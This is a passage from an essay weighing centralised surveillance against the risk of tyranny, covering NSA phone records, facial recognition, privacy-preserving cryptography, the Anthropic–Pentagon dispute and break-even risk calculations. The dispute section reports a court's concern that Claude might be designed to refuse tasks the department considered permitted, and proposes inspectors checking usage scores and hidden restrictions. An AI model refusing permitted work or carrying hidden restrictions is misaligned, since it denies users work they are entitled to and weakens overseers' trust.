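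Even with AI, there are few past plotters to train a detector on. If a detector recognised all 50 plotters in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 94 per cent, within the usual margin of error. The rate could be lower still against people who changed their habits because they knew about the system. Some people also talk about violence without having decided to commit any, and more computing power won't reveal a decision they haven't made.

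Police get better results when they know whom they are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025, its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. The police figures do not count wanted people whom the cameras missed. Even at this low error rate, scanning 100 million people every day would produce about 120,000 false alerts a year. The software compares each face with a list of wanted people, so an officer can usually settle a doubtful match by asking for identification, but there is no equally quick way to check a suspected plan.

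Cameras can deter ordinary crime too. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras, compared with places without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. This is weak evidence about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because the fear of being caught does not deter people in that group.

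### The American phone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. This is the best-documented attempt to find terrorists by collecting data about everyone. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

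According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to terrorism before analysts could search for it. Analysts could then retrieve the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach just over a million numbers.

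The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The programme also supplied extra leads about known suspects, but these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It saved investigators time by helping show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

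This is strong evidence about that programme, because the board received classified briefings and the government had good reason to present its best cases. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do with the same records, since the analysts mostly followed links from one number to the next. But the FBI could also use better AI to investigate people it already suspects, so the case for collecting everyone's records depends on how much those records would add.

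Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the bulk records with the telephone companies. The NSA still received 434 million records concerning more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, although the total included duplicates. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, reports that 15 intelligence reports cited the records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of these, the FBI looked into one person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had problems complying with the rules.

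The board thought much better of Section 702, a programme that targets foreigners abroad, and judged it a strong and effective tool against terrorism, according to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*. The base rate helps to explain why targeting works better. If investigators had good reasons to suspect 10,000 people, including all 100 plotters, the detector from the first example would flag 99 plotters and only about ten innocent people. But targeting would miss any plotter whom nobody had reason to suspect, and it still picks up messages from Americans who write to the targets.

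### What surveillance does to everyone else

The board found no evidence that NSA officials had deliberately misused the phone records to harass or intimidate anyone. It still considered the harm serious, because people who want to keep a lawful activity private, such as journalists' sources, may give it up when they know the government has a record of their calls.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this kind of chilling effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He examined how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. He then tested whether the trend changed when the Snowden story broke in June 2013. Views fell suddenly by nearly 30 per cent, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

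The comparison makes a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely explanation. But other news may have contributed to the drop, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism just before the Snowden story. View counts also can't show who stopped reading, or whether they found the information elsewhere. The study supports the claim that people avoid lawful reading when they think someone is watching, but it doesn't measure how much this harmed public debate.

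Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied a more direct form of control in China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), they combined almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

To find out whether the technology then reduced unrest, the four economists used the weather, because people protest more on fine days and local governments can't control the weather. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, some of it for commercial customers.

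This is good evidence that facial recognition can help an authoritarian government suppress protest, but news reports miss some protests, and may miss more where the authorities are strictest. Governments that bought the software often bought better cameras too, and may have changed their policing in other ways, so the separate effect of the AI is uncertain. The study also does not show what the same software would do in a country with independent courts and a free press.

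London and the Chinese cities both use facial recognition software. The most important differences are who decides which faces to look for, what happens after a match, and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

### A system kept in reserve

Bostrom argued that a government that waits for a specific danger before building a surveillance system might have only days or hours to complete something that takes years. This argument is strongest for attacks that are fast and irreversible. Bostrom points out that carbon emissions, by contrast, take time to build up to dangerous levels, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate missing a few.

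Waiting could also lead to a cruder response. Bostrom imagines a frightened government locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, as judged by unreliable indicators. This is close to the second row of the table above, where the government would imprison about 10,000 innocent people to stop 99 plotters. A better system built earlier might spare most of those innocent people.

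The standby system Bostrom considers instead creates the risk of turnkey totalitarianism, because a new ruler would only have to turn on equipment for total control that was already in place. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that could be activated only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone could still abuse them later. If the chance of such abuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in 50 years would be about 40 per cent.

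It is also unclear how much of the system could stay switched off. A detector needs recent data to recognise normal behaviour, and investigators who receive a warning want to know what a suspect did last month. The government would probably have to collect data all the time and restrict only who could search it. The NSA's first phone programme worked this way, storing everyone's records for five years and allowing searches only of numbers that an official had approved.

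That programme gives some support to both sides. The oversight board found that breaches of the programme's rules were generally unintentional, which suggests that officials can have access to a lot of information without using it to persecute people. But the programme was secret for over a decade, and the board concluded that the law the government relied on did not authorise it. Good behaviour by one set of officials is also weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

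### Searching without seeing

Structured transparency tries to make some kinds of abuse technically difficult instead of just forbidding them. It reveals only the information needed for an agreed purpose, and only to an agreed party. A sniffer dog, for example, can indicate that a suitcase may contain explosives without showing anyone the rest of the contents. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020).

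DNA screening can work in a similar way. Customers don't want outsiders to see their research, and the list of dangerous sequences would itself be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening service co-founded by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, uses cryptography to protect both. In simplified form, the method has five steps:

1. The company's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. If each piece is 30 letters long, an order of 1,000 letters gives 971 pieces.
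2. It turns each piece, x, into a number, H(x), and disguises that number by raising it to a random secret power, r.
3. Three independent organisations each hold part of a secret key: k₁, k₂ and k₃. Each raises the disguised number to the power of its own part and returns the result.
4. The company's computer multiplies the three results to get H(x)^(r(k₁+k₂+k₃)). It then removes r, which leaves the code H(x)^(k₁+k₂+k₃).
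5. It sends this code to a database containing codes for dangerous pieces, made with the same key, and learns whether there is a match.

The calculation uses arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards to find the power is practically impossible. The three organisations see only disguised numbers. The database's operator sees codes but can't connect them to DNA without the key, and the company never sees the list. If there is a match, a person can ask the customer for proof of permission to work with the pathogen.

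Screening also avoids much of the base-rate problem, because it looks for a distinctive object rather than an intention. Attackers are rare among customers, but an innocent customer can clear up a false match by producing a document. An attacker might still order pieces too short to recognise and join them together. Catching this would require linking each customer's orders over time and across companies, which means storing more data about every customer.

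### Other ways to limit what a watcher learns

The DNA method is one kind of encrypted computation, which lets people get an answer from data without seeing the data. A simpler kind could help detect an outbreak. Say three hospitals have 4, 7 and 2 patients with an unusual fever. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, such as 19, −8 and −7 for the first hospital. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals. Each hospital then adds up the numbers it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 13, the total number of patients, but no hospital has revealed its own count.

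Differential privacy protects people when someone publishes statistics about them. A computer adds a small random error to each result, so that nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's record was included. If D and D′ are two databases that differ by one person's record, a method M is differentially private when, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

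A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, including your record can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. A health service could publish a count of fever patients with this level of privacy and an average error of about two, which hardly matters if the true number is 400. But the method is useless for finding a single plotter, because it is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data.

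A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A DNA company could use one to prove to an inspector that it had screened every order in its records, without showing the orders. The proof would not reveal whether the company had left an order out of its records, so the inspector might still need to check the records against the company's chemical purchases or customers' receipts.

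Split permissions divide the power to open a record. A court, a police force and an independent commissioner could each hold part of a key, so nobody could read a suspect's messages unless all three agreed. This protects people from one corrupt official, but much less from a ruler who appoints all three. The key holders also can't take information back once investigators have read it.

### Who chooses what to look for

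Cryptography can enforce a rule about data, but people still have to choose the rule. If the operators of a DNA database added a harmless sequence because a powerful company wanted to know who was using it, the five steps would work as before. Customers would find the addition hard to notice, because the list is secret for good reasons.

In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photographs that their owners were uploading to iCloud. The phones would compare them with codes for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches, and it would use only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had listed. Critics replied that a government could order Apple to search for other images, such as protest posters. Few of them thought the cryptography was the main problem. Apple promised to refuse such orders,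 but abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Better rules for changing the list would help. They could require several independent bodies to approve each addition and allow auditors to inspect the list under strict security. They could also delay new entries, although a delay would be dangerous if the entry were a newly discovered pathogen. All of these safeguards depend on institutions that can refuse a government's request.

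Nielsen's idea of "provably beneficial" surveillance, which would have strong guarantees, has the same problem. Mathematicians may be able to prove that a system reveals only matches with an approved list, but whether the list is beneficial is a political question.

Protection also has to cover every way of collecting the information. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, the authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because the cameras people wore would show whatever they typed or read.

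### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier can also try to limit how a government uses its systems. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested how effective such a limit is.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

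In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic did not think a promise to obey the law was enough. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

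The department replied that it had no such plans. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official, said mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Amodei could count buying data about millions of people and analysing it with AI, while the department could consider that a lawful purchase.

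They also disagreed about who should decide. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over the department. A democratic argument for his view is that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. The counter-argument is that a company should be free to refuse work it thinks dangerous, provided the government can buy from someone else.

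Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said the department would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

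Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a security risk. But she accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

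On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in the other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

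Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to hear the case, because it has overturned decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

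The judges in both cases looked closely at what Anthropic could control, though neither case depended on whether the surveillance it refused to support would be legal. Lin found that the ban on mass surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. Both can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests and then have no access to it after delivery.

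The contract was therefore a weak protection against surveillance from the start. The department could have broken it without Anthropic knowing, and could turn to a competitor once the dispute became public. By refusing, Anthropic withheld its consent and made the disagreement public. But a law against buying and combining Americans' data without a warrant would bind the department whichever company supplied the AI.

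Somebody would still have to check that the department obeyed such a law. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each request, although Anthropic can't see the scores. An independent inspector with security clearance could examine the scores and a sample of the requests without showing military secrets to Anthropic. The inspector could also test the model for hidden restrictions, which the department itself was worried about. This would work only if the department couldn't delete the records or dismiss the inspector.

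## How to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of tyranny

A government that builds a strong central defence may prevent a catastrophe, but that government or a later one may use the defence to rule without effective checks. Encryption and independent inspectors make this abuse less likely but don't rule it out. Anyone deciding whether to build the defence therefore needs a way to compare the two dangers.

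### A break-even calculation

The simplest method multiplies each change in risk by the size of the loss. Centralised defence is worth having if

(C₀ − C₁) × L_C > (T₁ − T₀) × L_T + F.

C₀ and C₁ are the chances of a catastrophe without and with the defence, and T₀ and T₁ are the corresponding chances of a tyranny. L_C and L_T are the losses in a catastrophe and under a tyranny. F is the daily loss of freedom, which is certain even if rulers never abuse the system.

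Suppose, using invented numbers, that centralised defence lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of tyranny from 3 to 8 per cent. If the harm from a catastrophe is 1, the harm from tyranny is L_T, and the defence does no day-to-day harm, the expected benefit is 0.06 and the expected harm is 0.05 × L_T. These are equal when L_T is 1.2, so someone who thinks tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe should accept the defence, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad should reject it.

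| Assumptions | Fall in catastrophe risk | Daily cost | Rise in tyranny risk | Break-even value of L_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No daily cost | 6 points | 0 | 5 points | 1.2 |
| A small daily cost | 6 points | 0.01 | 5 points | 1.0 |
| The centre also adds 2 points of catastrophe risk | 4 points | 0.01 | 5 points | 0.6 |

In the last row, even someone who thought tyranny only two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe should reject the defence. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a few percentage points, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions with this method. Its main use is to show which assumptions they disagree about.

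A daily cost of 0.01 means that people would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe to be rid of it. Bostrom suggests that this cost might include people becoming guarded and conventional because they believe that everything they say is on record, and those with unpopular beliefs no longer finding refuge in anonymity. But he also expects benefits, such as less crime, less need for harsh punishments and more trust between strangers. The daily cost might be close to zero or even negative for some people, but very high for a dissident.

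### How much each outcome would destroy

Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. Extinction would be far worse than the number of additional deaths suggests. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose argument The New York Review of Books recounts, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's whole future.

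The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calculates that there would be 100 trillion future lives if eight billion people were alive at any time for the next million years and each lived for 80 years. He calls these figures guesses. On that count, more than 80,000 times as many lives would be lost through extinction as through an attack that killed 1.2 billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild.

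This seems to favour almost any measure that makes extinction less likely, but a permanent tyranny would affect the same 100 trillion lives. For this reason Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He means a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value and that nobody can change. If Ord is right, L_T could be close to 1 when the alternative is extinction, and much greater than 1 when the alternative is an attack from which humanity would recover.

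According to a summary on the EA Forum, Ord distinguishes dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Only some people want an enforced dystopia, such as the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, and most people want a desired one. A surveillance state whose citizens were proud of it could be a desired dystopia, and it would be hard to recognise as a disaster because few people would complain.

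Kind rulers could also do permanent damage. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The Romans kept slaves, and few of them thought it wrong. A small group that made today's values permanent might make an equally serious mistake without knowing it, and would have silenced the people most likely to point it out.

### Caplan's estimates

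In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He also says how his estimate would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None; everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
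| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

In Caplan's account, the number of countries matters so much because of how the twentieth century's totalitarian governments, which killed over 100 million civilians, came to an end. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese governments were secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and they changed course only after those leaders died. Some of the leaders who followed were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, and they knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

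A totalitarian government can hide the outside world from its future leaders by closing its borders. But it then stops learning from other countries, falls behind them and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would have no other countries to envy or fear, so it could stagnate without risking conquest. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would also be more stable than those of the past, because life would be equally bad in all of them.

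Caplan thinks better surveillance would help a government find dissidents, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real threat to such rule comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep such sceptics out of the party, and about drugs that could keep leaders alive indefinitely. Hadshar thinks AI could go on enforcing a dead dictator's values, which would also solve the problem of succession.

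In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop any country from monopolising a breakthrough for long enough to do this. The quick spread of AI capabilities since then supports his view so far, but it would be weaker evidence about a system that could rapidly improve itself.

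His figures rest on very few cases, and he says the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one. The 25 per cent figure also applies only to a single world government, whereas an agreement to inspect data centres, or a national police force with powerful AI, would leave many countries in existence.

The break-even value of L_T also depends on the period considered. With Caplan's figures, moving from many countries to one raises the risk of tyranny by almost 25 percentage points. If the move prevented only the 6 points of catastrophe risk in the earlier example, the break-even value would be about 0.24 before any daily cost. But catastrophe risk also builds up over 1,000 years. If world government cut it from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would fall from about 63 to 39 per cent, and the break-even value would be about 0.96.

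Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead to tyranny by persuading people to accept a world government. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer", which an inspector might search for anthrax, or sovereignty over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because the inspectors' employer might later want to control much more than freezers. He wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people thought. Still, he accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He and Bostrom therefore disagree largely about how likely the two disasters are.

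### Whether people could escape

Extinction is permanent, but people have escaped from many tyrannies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a permanent tyranny is not particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. A regime that already ruled the world would face no outside resistance. Past escapes depended on foreign armies or on new leaders who wanted something different, and a world government run by AI might prevent both.

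*Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a forum discussion, compares such a state to an animal's body. Animals have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell might become cancerous. Societies might likewise get better at suppressing dissent. But many animals do die of cancer, and their species survive because other members live on. A single world government would have no others to replace it, so one successful rebellion might end it.

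How long a tyranny lasts depends heavily on the yearly chance of escape. A tyranny that people had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would last 100 years on average, and would almost certainly end within 1,000. If the chance were 0.01 per cent, it would last 10,000 years on average. The value of L_T depends on how likely people think AI is to reduce the yearly chance of escape from the first figure to the second.

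Suppose, again with invented figures, that a permanent tyranny counts as 1, one that people eventually escape counts as 0.1, and 30 per cent of tyrannies are permanent. L_T would average 0.37, which is below every break-even value in the first table, so the defence would be worth having. If more than about 56 per cent were permanent, L_T would exceed 0.6 and the defence would fail the strictest of the three tests.

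Humanity can also recover from many catastrophes, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a third of its population. The argument that tyranny is the safer mistake because people can escape it therefore holds when the alternative is extinction or permanent collapse, but not when it is any disaster that meets Bostrom's threshold. For example, humanity could recover from an attack that killed 15 per cent of people, but not from a tyranny that never ended.

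Caplan raises the possibility that permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, and some people might hold that view. The comparison depends on how the subjects would live. Constant terror might make their lives worse than not living at all. But Caplan also mentions that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers no longer needed terror, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. That outcome would be less painful, but whether it would also be a smaller loss depends on what makes a life good, and estimating probabilities can't settle that.

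### What would happen without the defence

Centralised defence should be compared with the alternatives that are available, which may not include a safe and free society. Weak defence can also bring a strongman to power, as Buterin fears.

El Salvador shows how tyranny can begin. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in a weekend, and the legislature declared a state of emergency. The police then arrested more than 80,000 people, many without good evidence. Voters re-elected President Nayib Bukele by a huge margin in 2024, although many lawyers thought the constitution forbade it, and in 2025 his party abolished presidential term limits.

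The first example left this danger out. Suppose that without centralised defence there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack large enough to cause panic, and that one such attack in four leads to tyranny. That adds 5 points to the risk of tyranny. If centralised defence cuts the chance of the attack to 8 per cent, panic adds only 2 points. Centralised defence then raises the total risk of tyranny from 8 to 10 per cent, instead of from 3 to 8. If the daily cost and the added catastrophe risk stay the same, the break-even value rises from 0.6 to 1.5.

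Bostrom makes a similar comparison when he argues for building a surveillance system in calm times, since a government might otherwise build a worse one in a panic. He thinks the early system might be worth having even if it increased the risk of tyranny overall. But an early system does not always prevent a hasty one. In 1978 the United States passed a law requiring a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents within the country. After the attacks of September 2001, the president secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect some communications without going to that court.

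Suppose narrower measures (air filters, DNA screening and better software) together cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent and raised the risk of tyranny only from 3 to 4 per cent. Moving from these to full centralised defence, with a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and an 8 per cent risk of tyranny, would then reduce the first risk by 2 more points and raise the second by 4. Leaving aside any daily burden, the break-even value would be 0.5 instead of 1.2. 80,000 Hours makes this point without numbers. It rejects a choice between benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe because regulation, international agreements and technical progress might together be enough.

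A central power could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan blames such failures partly on the concentration of power and partly on fear, since in a totalitarian state a warning of disaster can sound like disloyalty. But Stalin's government built nuclear weapons remarkably fast once he made them a priority. Caplan concludes that such governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with the ones they take seriously. An AI monopolist would have less reason to neglect safety, because it would have no competitors to stay ahead of, but it might still misjudge the danger.

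### Comfort without power

The risk of tyranny counts for less against the risk of catastrophe if life under concentrated power would be good. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix Choussat argues that most people could live extraordinarily well even if a handful of politicians and company executives controlled superintelligent AI. AI might produce so much that its owners could give everyone a comfortable life for a tiny share of their wealth. Most people care about others at least a little, and only a few rulers would need to be generous enough to pay. He doesn't think inequality is harmful in itself if the poorest people have enough.

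Choussat thinks generous rulers could protect themselves with the same weapons that had made the monopoly necessary, even if rivals who spent nothing on the public had a competitive advantage. The United States could defeat North Korea in a war but does not try, because North Korea's nuclear weapons could do too much damage first. A generous ruler could make a similar threat against any ruler who planned to harm ordinary people. Choussat would still prefer to guarantee everyone's welfare and political rights when the first superintelligent system is built.

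A reader replied that people also enjoy power over others, and that many want it more than they want to be generous. The reader added that the rich always try to turn money into power, for example by lobbying or buying newspapers, so people without the power to protect their comfort would not keep it.

Having several rulers instead of one raises both the chance that at least one is generous and the chance that at least one is cruel. If there were ten rulers and each had a 20 per cent chance of being willing to support the whole population, the chance that at least one would is about 89 per cent. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of wanting to torment people, the chance that at least one would is about 40 per cent. Choussat answers that the generous rulers could threaten the cruel ones. A single ruler would face no such threat, but the threat requires several people to hold weapons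 that could devastate civilisation and to be willing to use them, which would bring back part of the danger that the monopoly was meant to remove.

In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason to count insecurity as a loss even if the comfort lasts. He argues that to be secure, people need both safety and an assurance of it, so that they can make plans. He takes this partly from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the fear of losing what we have can stop us from enjoying it. The subjects of a generous monopolist might be healthy and rich all their lives and still be unable to count on remaining so from one year to the next.

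### Whose liberty buys whose security

Even if the estimates were perfect, some people would still object to the formula because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them. A daily cost of 0.01 could mean that everyone loses 1 per cent of what they value, or that 1 per cent of people lose everything.

In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, Waldron (2010) distinguishes trade-offs within one person's life from trade-offs between people. Drivers who have to wear seat belts lose a little freedom and gain some safety. Airline passengers who have to take off their shoes are all inconvenienced and all share the benefit. But if an airline removes some Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, the men lose their liberty and other people gain whatever security results. Some people lose their safety as well. In July 2005, London police looking for suspected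 bombers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician.

Targeted surveillance works better than watching everyone and exposes fewer people, but it puts most of the burden on people who resemble earlier attackers, while the majority enjoys the protection. Watching everyone shares the loss of privacy more equally, though particular people would still be falsely accused. Bostrom imagines a frightened public that locks up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which would make the public safer by taking away those people's liberty.

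Waldron draws on Robert Nozick and John Rawls, two philosophers who disagreed about much else. Nozick argued that a person can accept pain at the dentist for a later benefit, but society can't make the same trade because it consists of separate people, each with one life. On this view, rights limit what anyone may take from one person to benefit others, and a government that reweighs them whenever danger increases doesn't treat them as rights. A government could use the formula to choose among policies that respect everyone's rights, but not to decide whether to respect those rights.

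These limits may still give way in extreme cases. Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger could justify rethinking some liberties, but not the ban on torture, which lawmakers made absolute because they knew people would want to reconsider it in a panic. Nozick left open whether rights must hold even when violating them would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". An engineered pandemic that killed billions would surely be such a horror. But a government would face only some chance of that pandemic, and if any small chance were enough to override a right, the right would give people very little protection.

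Consent offers another way to justify the sacrifice. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, people accept a government because they want protection. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* uses this idea to argue that there can be no balance between liberty and security, because nobody can enjoy liberty without personal safety. Waldron replies that even if people value security only because it lets them enjoy their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. John Locke made a similar complaint in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that people who accepted an absolute ruler for protection would be escaping from polecats and foxes only to let lions devour them.

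Actual consent is also hard to obtain. A majority can vote for surveillance that will mostly affect a minority, even if that minority doesn't agree to it. Nobody can ask future generations, who would live under a permanent system for far longer than the people who voted for it.

### The defence of balancing

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend balancing liberty against security in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, as long as the measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that judges should not second-guess these decisions.

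Their case rests on what they call the security–liberty frontier. When policy is wasteful, a government can improve both security and liberty. Once it has made every such improvement, it can increase one only by reducing the other. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) thought the frontier's existence was unassailable. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, says that none of the many critiques undermines the idea, and that some merely redefine liberty as a part of security or the reverse. Waldron partly agrees, since he also warns against using word games to make the conflict disappear.

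The frontier is compatible with most of Waldron's objections. Two policies could provide the same total security and liberty while one spread the burden across everyone and the other placed it on a minority. The frontier also gives no reason to let the executive choose between them without supervision. A review of the book, also called *Terror in the balance*, argues that judges should at least make sure a security measure is reasonable, as they do for other government agencies' actions.

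Posner and Vermeule would welcome air filters and software repairs, which make people safer without reducing their liberty. Governments that have not yet paid for such measures are still some way from the frontier, where more security requires less liberty.

Posner and Vermeule's approach is most convincing when a government that has given up too much liberty in an emergency can restore it afterwards. That is a reasonable hope for a curfew, which is easy to lift. It is much less reasonable for a system that lets its operators stay in power against everyone else's wishes, because people who later found they had struck the wrong balance could no longer change it.
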